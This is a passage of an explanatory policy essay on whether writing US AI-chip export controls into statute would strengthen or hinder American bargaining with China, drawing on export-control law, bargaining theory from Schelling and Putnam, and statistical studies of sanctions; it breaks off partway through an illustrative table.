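# Legislatures as commitment devices in international bargaining over AI compute

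## What it means to put a compute restriction into law

Compute is the computing power, most of it from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most capable AI chips to China through agency rules, which a president can order officials to rewrite. Some members of Congress would rather codify the restrictions, which means putting them into a law that both chambers pass. Codification might work as a commitment device, an arrangement that makes it difficult or impossible for a government to go back on a threat or a promise. It might also leave the government with a policy that it cannot change when it should.

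The choice matters in December 2026. In November the US government issued new rules to limit Chinese access to advanced chips, and China's Commerce Ministry complained that they violated understandings between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. Yet *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that on 24 November the ministry extended a pause in its own curbs on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The two presidents plan to meet again in December at a Group of 20 summit in Florida, and very little in US law would stop Trump from offering to relax the November rules there. He has bargained over chips before. *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told lawmakers that Trump personally negotiated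 the government's share of the company's H200 chip sales to China, opening at 50% and settling for 25%.

Suppose Congress had passed a statute that forbade Trump to relax the compute restrictions. Because Trump could not make a better offer, Xi would have less reason to hold out for one, but also less reason to concede anything.

American politicians do not divide neatly by party over chip export controls. Senate Democrats pressed Trump on the controls when he met Xi in September, as Roll Call reported in *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). But a Republican committee chairman wrote the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to give Congress a say over chip exports, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42 to 2 in January 2026. When a social media post attacked the bill as an assault on presidential authority, the White House AI adviser David Sacks replied "Correct",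 as Khawam (2026) recounts in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*.

### Why chips, and what a licence does

Most AI chips are graphics processing units, which do many calculations at once. Developers need them for training, which means building a model from vast datasets, and for inference, which means running the finished model to answer users. Governments restrict chips rather than algorithms or data largely because chips are physical goods that few firms can make. American companies such as Nvidia and AMD design them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and American, Japanese and Dutch firms build the machines that chip factories need. Chinese firms also design AI processors, but Chinese factories cannot make enough advanced ones for the country's AI developers. Khawam quotes Matt Pottinger, a former US deputy national security adviser, who calls this shortage "the central bottleneck" in China's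 effort to overtake the United States.

A country can gain access to compute without importing chips. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from renting data centres abroad, and another 7% from smuggled chips. A law that covers only legal chip sales would therefore miss much of the compute its sponsors worry about.

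An export licence is the government's permission to ship a controlled item to a particular buyer or country. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security grants or refuses these licences, and its decisions depend heavily on the default it sets for its reviewers. Until January 2026, they reviewed applications to sell the H200 chip to China under a "presumption of denial". The bureau then switched to "case-by-case review", with a cap on volumes and some conditions on buyers. This change turned a near-ban into a regulated trade without a vote in Congress.

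### Who can undo a restriction

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and Congress has handed much of that power to the president. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the basis for ordinary export licensing, including for chips. Its central section, *Authority of the President*, provides that "the President shall control" exports of items under US jurisdiction. The wording is mandatory, but the section names no chip, country or performance threshold, so the president largely decides what the duty requires. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the basis for most financial sanctions. Once a president has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat, it allows him to block property and payments and to prohibit imports or exports. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs, but the ruling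 left the power to prohibit exports in place (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs*, 2026).

Every chip control thus rests on a statute already. Codification moves the details out of the president's hands, and the ladder of legal forms looks like this:

| Form | Who can undo it | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | The agency that issued it | Days |
| Agency rule | The agency, usually on the president's instruction | Days to weeks |
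| Executive order under IEEPA | The president or any successor; Congress by passing a law | One signature; it also lapses if the president fails to renew the emergency each year |
| Statute | Congress and the president together, or Congress over a veto; the president alone only where a clause permits | Months at best, sometimes decades |

Export rules are even easier to rewrite than most agency rules. Another section of the U.S. Code exempts them from the parts of the Administrative Procedure Act that normally require agencies to take public comment and let opponents challenge a rule in court. The president must give two congressional committees advance notice and an explanation of any amendment, but the section sets no waiting period.

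Measures that a president can drop at will may still last for decades. Casey, Rennack and Elsea (2024), in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, counted 69 national emergencies declared under that law up to January 2024. Of these, 39 were still in force, and the oldest, which President Carter declared in 1979 over the seizure of US embassy staff in Iran, was in its fifth decade. Successive presidents had kept renewing them.

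### The standard clauses

How tightly a statute binds depends on a few standard clauses, and the first thing to check in them is the verb. "May" leaves the president a choice, while "shall" removes it only if Congress also specifies the item and the outcome. The AI OVERWATCH Act would specify both for the most advanced chips by requiring the Commerce Department to refuse every licence to ship them to countries such as China and Russia.

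Most restrictive statutes include a waiver, a power to suspend the restriction. Under the 2017 Russia sanctions law, as currently codified, the president may waive certain sanctions if he determines that doing so is in the national security interest, subject to congressional review. The No Technology for Terror Act of 2024, which tightens export controls on Iran, gives the Commerce Secretary a similar power on condition that the Secretary sends four committees a report naming the waived requirements and the reasons. A waiver on these terms leaves a determined president nearly as free as he would be if the restriction had been imposed by executive order, except that he cannot act quietly.

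Ending a restriction permanently tends to be harder. Some statutes require the president to certify to Congress that the other country has met certain conditions first. Under Section 401 of the 2010 Iran sanctions act, reproduced in the Congressional Research Service's *Iran* (2026), most of the act expires 30 days after the president certifies that Iran has stopped supporting international terrorism and has given up, and verifiably dismantled, its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its ballistic missiles. Even a complete agreement on the nuclear programme alone could not satisfy that clause.

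The subsection that holds this clause is headed "Sunset", but the word more often means a fixed date on which a provision expires unless Congress renews it. The No Technology for Terror Act has such a date, seven years after enactment. A sunset removes a restriction's legal basis but does not always end the restriction. When the Export Administration Act expired in the 1970s, Presidents Nixon and Ford continued its export controls under an older emergency law, as Casey and colleagues describe. Later presidents used IEEPA in the same way, and in 2018 Congress provided that the surviving rules would stand until modified or revoked, according to the U.S. Code.

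The remaining clause is the review period, which requires the president to report a planned action and then wait. The Russia Sanctions Review Act of 2017, which the House reprints in *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*, requires a report to Congress before certain changes to Russia sanctions. The Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015 gives Congress 30 days to review a nuclear agreement, during which the president may not grant relief from statutory sanctions. Congress can use the review period to vote against the plan, though such a vote has had much less force since 1983.

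### *INS v. Chadha* and the two-thirds problem

For half a century Congress had delegated power to presidents on condition that it could overrule their decisions without passing another law, as Fisher explains in *The Legislative Veto*. Depending on the statute, a vote of both chambers, one chamber or even one committee was enough, and the president could not veto the result.

The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the one-house legislative veto in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). An immigration judge had suspended the deportation of Jagdish Rai Chadha, a student who had overstayed his visa, and the House of Representatives cancelled the suspension by its own resolution. The majority held that the resolution was legislation because it changed the legal rights of a person outside Congress, so it had to pass both chambers and go to the president for signature or veto. Two weeks later the Court applied the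 rule to vetoes by both chambers. Courts generally struck out only the veto clause, as the Congressional Research Service documents in *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026), so presidents kept the delegated powers without the condition Congress had attached.

Congress adapted by using joint resolutions, which do go to the president, and in 1985 it rewrote the procedure for ending national emergencies this way. A president can now veto a resolution that would block the president's own action, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. With every member voting, that is 290 representatives and 67 senators, where 218 and 51 were once enough, so 34 senators can sustain a veto. The longest record is on arms sales. Khawam reports that members have introduced about 300 resolutions of disapproval against them under a 1976 procedure, and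 none has blocked a sale.

Congress has somewhat more influence than those failures suggest. The State Department consults the relevant committees informally before formally notifying Congress of a sale, and it generally holds back if a chair or senior minority member objects. A disapproval vote can also succeed after a change of president, if the new president doesn't want to defend the old one's decision.

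Requiring affirmative approval reverses the default. The action takes effect only if both chambers vote for it, so either chamber can block it by doing nothing. The Congressional Research Service notes that this procedure is slower and takes up floor time. It also notes an unsettled constitutional objection. If Congress leaves the president's existing authority in place but requires approval for its use, a chamber that doesn't act may be exercising the kind of veto that *Chadha* forbade.

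Putting a compute restriction into law matters for bargaining because a president then needs more senators on his side to relax it. While chip controls are agency rules, he needs only 34 senators to sustain his veto if Congress tries to stop him from relaxing them. Once the controls are in a statute without a waiver, he needs Congress to amend it, and 41 senators can block the amendment because ordinary bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate.

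### Threats, promises and the difference between them

A government that uses chip controls as leverage makes two commitments. It threatens to keep the controls until the other side concedes, and it promises to lift or ease them afterwards and not put them straight back. Each commitment is credible if the other side believes it, and the other side may believe one but not the other. A statute that provides no way to lift the controls makes the threat more credible and the promise less credible. In bargaining theory, such a statute shrinks the win-set, the set of foreign deals that could win the necessary approval at home.

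Chinese officials seem to notice that the present rules do not firmly bind the United States. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, told The Straits Times that his side was being patient while the United States "tries to decide what they want to do". This is only one remark, and he may have had diplomatic reasons for making it, but it is consistent with a government that thinks the rules may not last.

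US dealings with Iran in 2026 showed the weakness of an executive promise. In a June memorandum of understanding, the United States promised waivers for Iranian oil exports and, in a final deal, an end to "all types of sanctions". The Treasury Department licensed oil sales on 22 June and revoked the licence on 7 July. Iran had resumed firing on ships in the Strait of Hormuz in the meantime, so the revocation was not simply a breach of faith, but the Treasury needed only one document to withdraw the relief. The promise to end all sanctions was even harder to believe from the start, because many of them were written into law, and the president could end some of those only by certifying facts about Iranian conduct that a peace deal would not by itself bring about.

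Credibility also differs from durability, which is how long a restriction stays in force, and from rigidity, which is the government's inability to change a restriction when it would gain from doing so. The emergency orders that presidents have renewed for decades are durable but not rigid. A statute with a broad waiver can stay in force just as long while everyone involved expects the president to waive it. A restriction's long life is therefore poor evidence that anyone abroad believed a threat, and no evidence of whether they believed a promise.

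Any codified restriction can be judged by whether the government kept enforcing it, whether it won concessions the other side would not have made anyway, and how much harm the lost flexibility did, whether through deals that fell through or rules that outlived their purpose. A law can stay in force and still fail the other two tests.

The evidence on all three is mostly American, because the United States has a long record of sanctions statutes, its firms design the chips, and its constitution lets the legislature oppose the executive for years. In a parliamentary system the government normally commands a majority, and the majority that passed a restriction can repeal it, so a statute constrains a prime minister mainly when a coalition partner or rebels in the governing party want it to. Governments can also make different promises within one agreement. In the 2015 nuclear agreement with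 Iran, the European Union undertook to terminate its nuclear-related sanctions regulation, while the United States undertook only to "cease the application" of its sanctions and to seek legislation to end them up to eight years later.

China's legislature, the National People's Congress, has never voted down a bill from the leadership, so Xi cannot plausibly tell an American president that his lawmakers would reject a deal. The Commerce Ministry can pause or resume the mineral curbs itself. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University described this arrangement to The Straits Times as a "re-escalation switch", which Beijing keeps in case Washington's next move on chips goes further.

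## Bargaining theory: when a legislature helps a negotiator and when it blocks a deal

An American president, unlike Xi, can plausibly blame his legislature for refusing a deal. Bargaining theorists have argued for decades over whether this helps him. Broadly, they find that a legislature somewhat tougher than the president can get him better terms, while a much tougher one can leave him with no deal. They have paid less attention to whether a legislature can make a promise of relief believable.

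### Schelling's case for tied hands

The economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) uses a house sale to show how a negotiator can gain by limiting his own options. The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, the seller knows this, and the seller would accept much less. The buyer wants to pay $16,000. If he merely announces that $16,000 is his limit, the seller has no reason to believe him. So he signs an enforceable contract to forfeit $5,000 to a third person if he pays more than $16,000, and he shows it to the seller. Any higher price, plus the forfeit, would now cost the buyer more than the house is worth to him, so the seller must take $16,000 or lose the sale.

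Schelling thought the same logic applied to governments. He later recalled, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, that he had seen it in practice during five years of aid and military negotiations in Europe and Washington. When US officials are free to settle on whatever terms they can get, their partners expect them to give way rather than let the talks fail. When a law sets the officials' position and Congress clearly will not reconvene in time to change it, the partners have to treat that position as fixed. "An Essay on Bargaining" became the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), and political scientists now call this claim about legislatures the Schelling conjecture.

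A compute statute would bind a president less tightly than the bet binds the buyer. Congress now sits for most of the year, so a statute binds the president only because amending it is slow and enough members want to keep it. Schelling also noticed that the seller could offer the third person a modest sum to cancel the bet. Members of Congress are much easier to approach than he is. Chip companies lobby them, foreign diplomats court them, and the president can press them to change the law.

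Carrying out a threat that has failed to change the other side's behaviour usually hurts both sides, so both will look for a way out. Schelling argued that any visible loophole, such as a waiver, therefore weakens the threat in advance, and that a credible threat should leave as little as possible to judgement. But if a statute has no loophole and the threat fails, the two governments may both want to end the restriction and be unable to.

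Schelling distinguished promises from threats. A threat works best when the adversary cannot release the person who made it. A promise has to give the other party some hold over the person who made it, and Schelling's example is a company's "right" to be sued. A company that could not be sued would find it hard to borrow money or sign contracts. China has no court that can force Washington to keep chip sales open.

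### Putnam's two-level game

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) places Schelling's point in a wider account of diplomacy, the two-level game. Leaders bargain with each other at the first level, and at the second each needs people at home to accept the result. Putnam calls this acceptance ratification, and he includes informal approval by interest groups, agencies or public opinion as well as votes. Ratification need not be democratic. The Japanese military had a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty in 1930, and Xi may face similar limits from his party or army, though outsiders would find them hard to verify.

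A leader's win-set is the set of deals he could get approved at home. Two leaders can agree only where their win-sets overlap, so larger win-sets make agreement more likely. But a leader with a large win-set is easier to push around, because the other side knows he could get a worse deal approved. During the Panama Canal negotiations, the US Secretary of State used his side's small win-set as leverage by warning the Panamanians several times that 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. In the Falkland Islands talks between Britain and Argentina, one side or the other rejected several tentative agreements at home, and war became almost inevitable once it was clear that the win-sets did not overlap at all.

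The win-set depends heavily on what lawmakers would lose without an agreement. A senator content with the present chip controls loses nothing when talks fail, so she will accept very few deals. A senator from a state hurt by Chinese trade retaliation will accept more.

Putnam also distinguished voluntary defection, in which a leader breaks a promise he could keep, from involuntary defection, in which he wants to keep it but cannot get it approved. Involuntary defection happened after the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, when Congress refused to abolish a customs rule, the American Selling Price, that US negotiators had agreed to end. In 1974 Congress tried to reassure trading partners by guaranteeing a yes-or-no vote on future trade deals, without amendments. By limiting its own powers, Congress made the president's promises easier to believe.

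Presidents can sometimes make credible promises without such help. At the 1978 Bonn summit, Jimmy Carter promised to lift US oil price controls by the end of 1980, while Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies. Germany and Japan acted more than six months before Carter did, so he could have reneged. He kept his promise, using his administrative powers because Congress had long blocked decontrol. Putnam attributes this to the political and diplomatic damage that reneging would have caused. The other governments had also worried about whether Carter could deliver, and he was careful to promise something within his own power.

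### A worked example

Suppose the strictness of US compute controls runs from 0 (no controls) to 100 (a complete ban). The status quo is 70, which stays in place if talks fail. China wants 0 and makes a single offer, which the American side can only accept or reject. Each player accepts any level at least as close to its ideal as 70 is.

The president's ideal is 40, which is 30 points from 70, so he will accept anything from 10 to 70, and China offers 10. Now suppose the deal also needs affirmative approval from a Congress whose decisive member has an ideal of 60. She accepts only 50 to 70, so China has to offer 50.

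| Who can stop the deal | Deals they all accept | Result | Distance from the president's ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| President alone | 10 to 70 | 10 | 30 |
| President, and Congress (ideal 60) by affirmative approval | 50 to 70 | 50 | 10 |
| President, and Congress (ideal 80) by affirmative approval | 70 only | No deal, controls stay at 70 | 30 |
| President, and Congress by a disapproval vote he can veto (decisive member for a two-thirds override: ideal 45) | 20 to 70 | 20 | 20 |
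| President with an unlimited waiver, whatever Congress wants | 10 to 70 | 10 | 30 |

If the decisive member's ideal is 80, that member rejects every relaxation, although the president and China would both prefer any level between 10 and 70. With a vetoable disapproval vote, a deal at 20 can survive even if most members oppose it, because the member whose vote would complete the override doesn't object strongly enough to join them. An unlimited waiver removes the effect of Congress.

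The president does best with a Congress only a little tougher than he is. If the decisive member's ideal is *c*, between 40 and 70, China has to offer 2*c* − 70. At *c* = 55, the deal matches the president's ideal of 40. Each point that *c* rises above 55 moves the deal two points further from his ideal, and at *c* = 70 no deal is possible.

The result depends on China making the offer. If the president made it, he could propose 40 and China would accept, since 40 is better for China than 70. A Congress with an ideal of 60 would then hurt him by forcing him up to 50. In general, a constraint is most useful to a negotiator who would otherwise do badly. Washington controls the chips, but Trump has often seemed keener than Xi to settle, so it is debatable whether this describes the US.

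### What the formal models changed

Putnam offered a metaphor and hoped others would formalize it. The models that followed differ mostly in their assumptions about what the players know and how much lawmakers dislike having no deal.

*When and How Do Domestic Constraints Matter?* (Iida, 1993) examines how the effect of a domestic constraint depends on whether leaders know what their own lawmakers will accept. If they know, the constraint may or may not improve their terms, but it does not endanger ratification, because nobody signs a deal that is bound to fail. If they do not know, ratification can fail, though a constrained negotiator may still do better on average than an unconstrained one.

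To see why, suppose in the worked example that there is a 70% chance that the decisive member of Congress has an ideal of 60 and a 30% chance that it is 65. An offer of 60 is certain to pass. An offer of 50 passes only if her ideal is 60, and otherwise the controls stay at 70. The average result of offering 50 is 56, which China prefers to a certain 60. China therefore offers 50, and the deal fails 30% of the time, although everyone would have accepted 60. In a later paper, *Involuntary Defection in Two-Level Games* (1996), Iida argued that incomplete information about domestic actors is crucial to explaining ratification failures, and that institutions affect bargaining partly by revealing information.

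In *The Logic of 2-Level Games with Endogenous Domestic Coalitions* (1994), Jongryn Mo dropped Putnam's assumption that the negotiator merely serves constituents and gave her an interest of her own. The players divide a sum of money, and domestic players can reject an offer in the hope of making the next one. Strong domestic players help the negotiator because they give the foreign side less to gain from delay. But the negotiator can lose if a domestic player with a veto becomes more demanding. Mo's 1995 paper on agents who can veto the negotiator's deal also has players who divide a sum and care only about their own shares.

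In *Strategic Ratification*, Macartan Humphreys traced the effects in the 1994 model to the chance that a domestic rival will take over the negotiations. When he set that chance to zero, the domestic constraint made no difference. Lawmakers who get nothing from any of the offers have no reason to prefer one to another or to hold out, so a president cannot credibly cite opposition from members of Congress who are indifferent to chips.

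Milner and Rosendorff (1997), in *Democratic Politics and International Trade Negotiations*, modelled two countries bargaining over trade protection, where the legislature wants more protection than the executive. They used the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. When no election is expected, pointing to a hawkish legislature wins foreign concessions only if the legislature is not too hawkish, as in the worked example. An election makes the executive unsure what the legislature will want. As the two branches' preferences then move further apart, ratification fails more often, outcomes become more protectionist, and the executive loses influence over the foreign country. Butler (2004), in *Modeling Compromise at the International Table*, objected that this way of modelling the bargain leaves too little room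 for compromise, so the predicted terms deserve less trust than the direction of the effects.

The effect of a domestic constraint also depends on whether the other side is constrained. *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints* (Tarar 2001) models two constrained negotiators. If one faces a high constraint and the other only a low or medium one, the first gets a better deal than if neither were constrained, and the second gets a worse one. In theory this favours Washington over Beijing. With incomplete information, though, the advantage can shrink or reverse, and in one equilibrium the sides delay for so long that both end up worse off than if neither had been constrained. *Constituencies and Preferences in International Bargaining* (Tarar 2005) finds that an executive with a national constituency, such as an elected president, benefits from being constrained. Humphreys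 points out that this result depends on lawmakers receiving something if they refuse to ratify.

Humphreys's own model assumes that lawmakers do badly without a deal but can reject one offer in the hope of a better one. Two negotiators take turns making offers, and everyone prefers an early deal to a late one. If the lawmakers prefer their own negotiator's offer strongly enough to wait for it, the foreign side has to improve its terms. This usually helps the home negotiator, especially when the lawmakers are patient. In an exceptional case, both negotiators lose. In Humphreys's two-issue example, they score 9 and 10 out of 10 when lawmakers don't have to ratify the deal. When patient lawmakers must also agree, the second negotiator has to change her offer on an issue where the two negotiators barely disagreed, and the scores fall to 8.3 and 9.7.

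The two-issue version also shows how a foreign government might win over a legislature by conceding on a second issue. Suppose both presidents would tolerate Chinese purchases of American farmland but Congress wants to stop them. China could win votes in Congress by conceding on farmland, without conceding anything more on chips. Humphreys found that a negotiator gains from lawmakers who are extreme on the disputed issue but agree with her on the rest.

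His model fits lawmakers whose states are losing money from the dispute. Putnam's win-set better describes lawmakers who would happily keep the present chip controls for another decade, and it predicts deadlock.

### Audience costs

A president may also keep to a position because he would lose support by retreating. The political scientist James Fearon modelled these "audience costs" in 1994 as a public crisis between two states, in which each can attack, back down or let the crisis continue at any moment. A leader who backs down loses support at home, and the loss grows the longer the crisis lasts. The side whose leader would lose more is less likely to back down, and after a certain point neither side will. Fearon suggested that democracies might generate audience costs more easily, which would help their leaders to show resolve.

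A statute can add to these costs even if it has a waiver. Few voters notice when officials change how they review licences, but a president who has to report a waiver to Congress gives his opponents something to use against him. This is a weaker constraint than a law he cannot waive, and it works only if voters or lawmakers care. Researchers have used survey experiments to test whether voters punish leaders in this way. Trump cannot run for president again, so he probably has less to fear from voters than a first-term president.

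In 1997 Fearon distinguished tying hands from sinking costs. A leader ties his hands when he arranges to suffer later if he backs down. He sinks a cost when he spends something up front that he won't recover whatever happens, for example by mobilising troops. Fearon found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely. The sales that American chip companies have already lost are a sunk cost. China may infer from them that Washington cares about the export controls, but they give a president no reason to keep the controls next year.

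Elections can block deals even without a ratification vote. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) presents a model in which voters choose between candidates based on what they expect each to do in future. In this model, a hawkish leader may reject deals that would benefit both countries, and in extreme cases may accept worse terms than a dove would.

### The promise of relief

The scale from 0 to 100 leaves out what China would give in return and whether it could trust the United States to keep its side. Suppose Washington offers relief worth 100 to China in exchange for an irreversible concession that lowers China's payoff by 60. If Washington soon withdraws the relief, China gains nothing from it. China will therefore compare 60 with 100 multiplied by the probability that the relief lasts.

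If that probability is 0.5, the relief has an expected value of 50 and China refuses, while at 0.8 the expected value is 80 and China accepts. The deal needs a probability above 0.6, and if the probability is lower, extra pressure on China does not raise it. Washington could offer more, but at 0.5 the relief would have to be worth over 120 if delivered. Putnam noted that doubt about ratification leads the other side to demand better terms, which gives it a motive to exaggerate its doubts.

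Congress could raise the probability by putting relief into law, but repealing a codified restriction would not be enough, because the president could reimpose the same control by agency rule under the Export Control Reform Act. Congress would also have to limit his power to do so, and members who distrust China are unlikely to vote for that.

The same law can also support a deal or prevent it, depending on who has to move first. Suppose that relief needs a vote in Congress, which has a 0.7 probability of succeeding, and that approved relief has a 0.8 probability of lasting. If China has to make its concession before the vote, the relief is worth only 0.7 × 0.8 × 100 = 56 and China refuses. If Congress votes first and approves the relief, it is worth 0.8 × 100 = 80 and China accepts.

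Schelling suggested dividing an exchange into small steps. If China makes ten concessions, each a loss of 6 to it, and receives relief worth 10 after each one, it never risks losing more than 6. Washington also has a reason to continue, because it would lose the remaining concessions if it cheated. Chip licences divide easily into quarterly quotas, though some concessions, such as closing a laboratory, may not. A clause that ends sanctions only after complete compliance, like the one in the 2010 Iran act, rules out this method unless the president can waive them.

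Lasting promises can also make agreements slower to reach. Fearon argued in a 1998 article, *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, that governments first bargain over which agreement to adopt and then have to enforce it. When they expect to deal with each other far into the future, enforcement is easier because a government that cheats would lose later cooperation. But they will also live with the terms for longer, so they have more reason to hold out for good ones. A relief law that no later president could undo might make the promise credible but slow the negotiation.

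### The case for flexibility

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made the classic case for rules over discretion in 1977. A government that makes the best choice at every moment can end up with worse results than one that follows a fixed rule, because people anticipate its choices. In one of their examples, a government wants to keep houses off a flood plain and announces that it will not pay for flood protection. People build there anyway, because they know that once the houses exist, protecting them will be the sensible choice.

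Chip controls can create a similar problem. Washington may want China to expect the controls to last until China makes a concession. But each year, lost sales make it tempting to relax them, and Chinese officials have reason to wait if they expect the president to give in. Kydland and Prescott thought institutions should make rules difficult and slow to change except in emergencies. They suggested that Congress could legislate economic rules that would take effect only after two years.

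The exception for emergencies matters because no legislature can foresee every case in which its rule will do harm. A chip that counts as advanced when Congress writes a threshold may be ordinary a few years later. A crisis over Taiwan could make relief from the rule far more valuable than it seemed when the law passed.

Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner modeled this problem for trade agreements in 2001, assuming that governments do not know how much pressure for protection they will face at home in future years. An escape clause lets a government break its obligations temporarily when that pressure is severe. Such clauses make agreements easier to reach and more durable, but only if governments face a penalty for using them. Without a penalty, a government will use the clause whenever it likes, and if the penalty is too high, it may abandon the agreement altogether.

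The same logic applies to a waiver in a compute statute. Suppose relaxing the controls is worth 10 to the president in an ordinary year and 80 in an emergency, which comes one year in ten. If he loses no political support by using a waiver, he uses it every year, and China can wait. Without a waiver, he holds firm every year but gives up the 80 when the emergency comes. If using a waiver loses him political support worth 30, he uses it only in the emergency, and China can expect him to hold firm nine years out of ten. The hard part is setting the size of that loss. Requiring a routine report to a committee may deter him too little, while requiring a vote in both chambers may deter any president even in an emergency.

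### Predictions that the evidence can test

Successful threats are hard to see in the record because the other side concedes before anyone carries them out. Sanctions laws that stay in force for decades will therefore include many failed threats, and simply counting those laws would understate what legislation can achieve. The theory still makes several predictions that the historical cases could contradict.

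1. Other governments should concede more when a president needs the consent of a moderately hawkish legislature than when he can act alone. The difference should disappear where the statute has a broad waiver.
2. When the decisive lawmakers prefer the existing restriction to any realistic deal, talks should fail or never begin, even if both leaders want an agreement. Such restrictions should last a long time and win few concessions.
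3. Legislatures should reject signed agreements mainly when negotiators have misjudged them, which is more likely around elections. Opposition that everyone knows about should show up earlier, in the terms of the deal or in the absence of talks.
4. Governments should give less in return for relief that a president can revoke alone. They should ask for legislation, insist on moving in steps, or hold back the concessions that they cannot reverse.
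5. Waivers that cost a president something should work better than free waivers or none at all. Restrictions with no exit should more often outlive their purpose, especially where the technology changes quickly.

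## Statistical studies and survey experiments on sanctions and agreements

Bargaining theory mostly makes predictions about what the other side concedes. Political scientists who study sanctions and treaties statistically know much more about how long they last, because the date one ended is easier to find in the record than the reason it ended. Few have compared sanctions that Congress wrote into law with sanctions that a president imposed alone, so the evidence on whether codification wins concessions is mostly indirect.

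### How often sanctions work

One standard source is the Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) dataset. Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014), in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005*, describe a version with 1,412 cases. In each, at least one government threatened or imposed sanctions on a single target to change its policies. The United States was the main sender in just over 48% of them. The dataset includes export controls only when the sender wants the target to change its policies. A chip control meant only to leave China with less compute could succeed without any Chinese concession, and the dataset would not include it.

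The success rate depends heavily on the definition of success:

| What counts as success | Share of all 1,412 cases | Share of the 1,024 cases with a known outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The target gave in, partly or fully | 27.2% | 37.5% |
| The target gave in, or the two sides negotiated a settlement | 40.8% | 56% |
| Coders judged that the sender met more of its goals than the target did | 32.2% | 44% |

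The shares of all cases count as failures the 388 cases that were still ongoing or whose outcome the coders could not establish. The sender usually makes concessions too in a negotiated settlement, so the 56% does not measure how often sanctions get a government what it asked for.

In the TIES data, 262 of the 576 successes, counting settlements, came while the sanction was still a threat. The success rate was 46% among the 567 cases that stopped at a threat and 37% among the 845 in which the sender imposed sanctions. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, had predicted that most successful coercion would end before anyone imposed sanctions, and his data on disputes over economic and regulatory goals supported him. The share of TIES successes that came at the threat stage, a little under half, is smaller than he predicted but still large.

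Most sanctions are also short. Nearly half of the TIES cases with a known end date were over within a year, three-quarters within 2.7 years and 95% within nine. The average was 2.4 years, which is an underestimate because it leaves out cases that had not ended. An older and smaller dataset, which concentrates on high-profile disputes, gives an average of 6.4 years. Morgan and his co-authors point out that early researchers studied single cases that were famous because they had dragged on without success. Generalizing from the best-known sanctions laws could lead to the same mistake.

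### Sanctions in statutes last longer

*A story of institutional misfit* (Hatipoğlu 2014) used the TIES data and found that US sanctions imposed by law lasted longer than those a president imposed by executive order. Hatipoğlu attributes the difference to laws having more veto points, meaning people or bodies who can each stop a change.

Hatipoğlu used duration analysis, which estimates the chance that a sanction still in force will end in the next period. It counts an unfinished sanction as having lasted at least until the data stop, so it can include long-running cases that a simple average omits. Suppose, for example, that executive sanctions have a 40% chance of ending each year and statutory ones 20%. The executive sanctions would last 2.5 years on average and the statutory ones five. After five years, 8% of the executive sanctions and 33% of the statutory ones would still be in force.

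Inertia comes from political incentives as well as legal form. Presidents keep renewing IEEPA emergencies that they could end alone, and until 2023 Congress had never attempted to terminate one. A president who renews an old emergency avoids a quarrel with the people who care about it, and hardly anyone rewards him for letting it lapse.

### The selection problem

Legislatures tend to write sanctions into law when they expect a dispute to last, so statutory sanctions may last longer simply because the disputes do. Suppose that sanctions last ten years in 50 stubborn disputes and two years in 50 mild ones, whatever their legal form. Congress passes laws in 40 of the stubborn disputes and 10 of the mild ones, and leaves the rest to the president. The average statutory sanction then lasts 8.4 years and the average executive one 3.6, even though the legal form had no effect on duration.

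The gap would disappear if researchers could compare disputes that were equally hard to resolve, but no dataset measures this. Researchers can control for the target's economy, its alliances and the issue in dispute, but not for the private expectations that also influence members of Congress and presidents.

*The Domestic and International Sources of Legislative Action on Economic Sanctions* (2026), by Jordan Tama, a political scientist at American University, and a co-author, provides direct evidence that Congress chooses its targets. It analyses US sanctions legislation from 1987 to 2014 using logistic regressions, which estimate how much each factor changes the odds of an event. Members were more likely to propose sanctions on countries that violated international norms or threatened global security, but less likely to approve sanctions on major buyers of US exports.

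Congress tends to sanction governments that threaten their neighbours and countries that buy little from the United States, and both habits probably make sanctions laws last longer. Aggressive governments seldom change course quickly, and few American exporters lobby to reopen a small market. The second habit also makes the record a poor guide to how long a law aimed at China would last, because China buys a great deal. Laws against small trading partners may have lasted because they cost American companies little, whereas Nvidia and its competitors would have every reason to keep pressing for repeal of a chip statute. The lopsided committee vote for the AI OVERWATCH Act suggests that chips may be an exception to Congress's usual caution about big markets, though a bill that clears committee may still not become law.

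Selection can also make statutes look less effective than they are, because if a target concedes before a bill passes and the bill is dropped, a study that counts only statutes misses that success. A cleaner test would compare bills that narrowly passed with similar bills that narrowly failed, but sanctions bills often get bipartisan support, so there are probably too few close votes.

### Who gives up first

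Sanctions can end because the target complies or because the sender gives up, and a statute could affect both. The invented figures below show how:

| Form of the chip controls | Yearly chance that China concedes | Yearly chance that Washington gives up | Average duration | Share ending in a Chinese concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency rule | 10% | 20% | 3.3 years | 33% |
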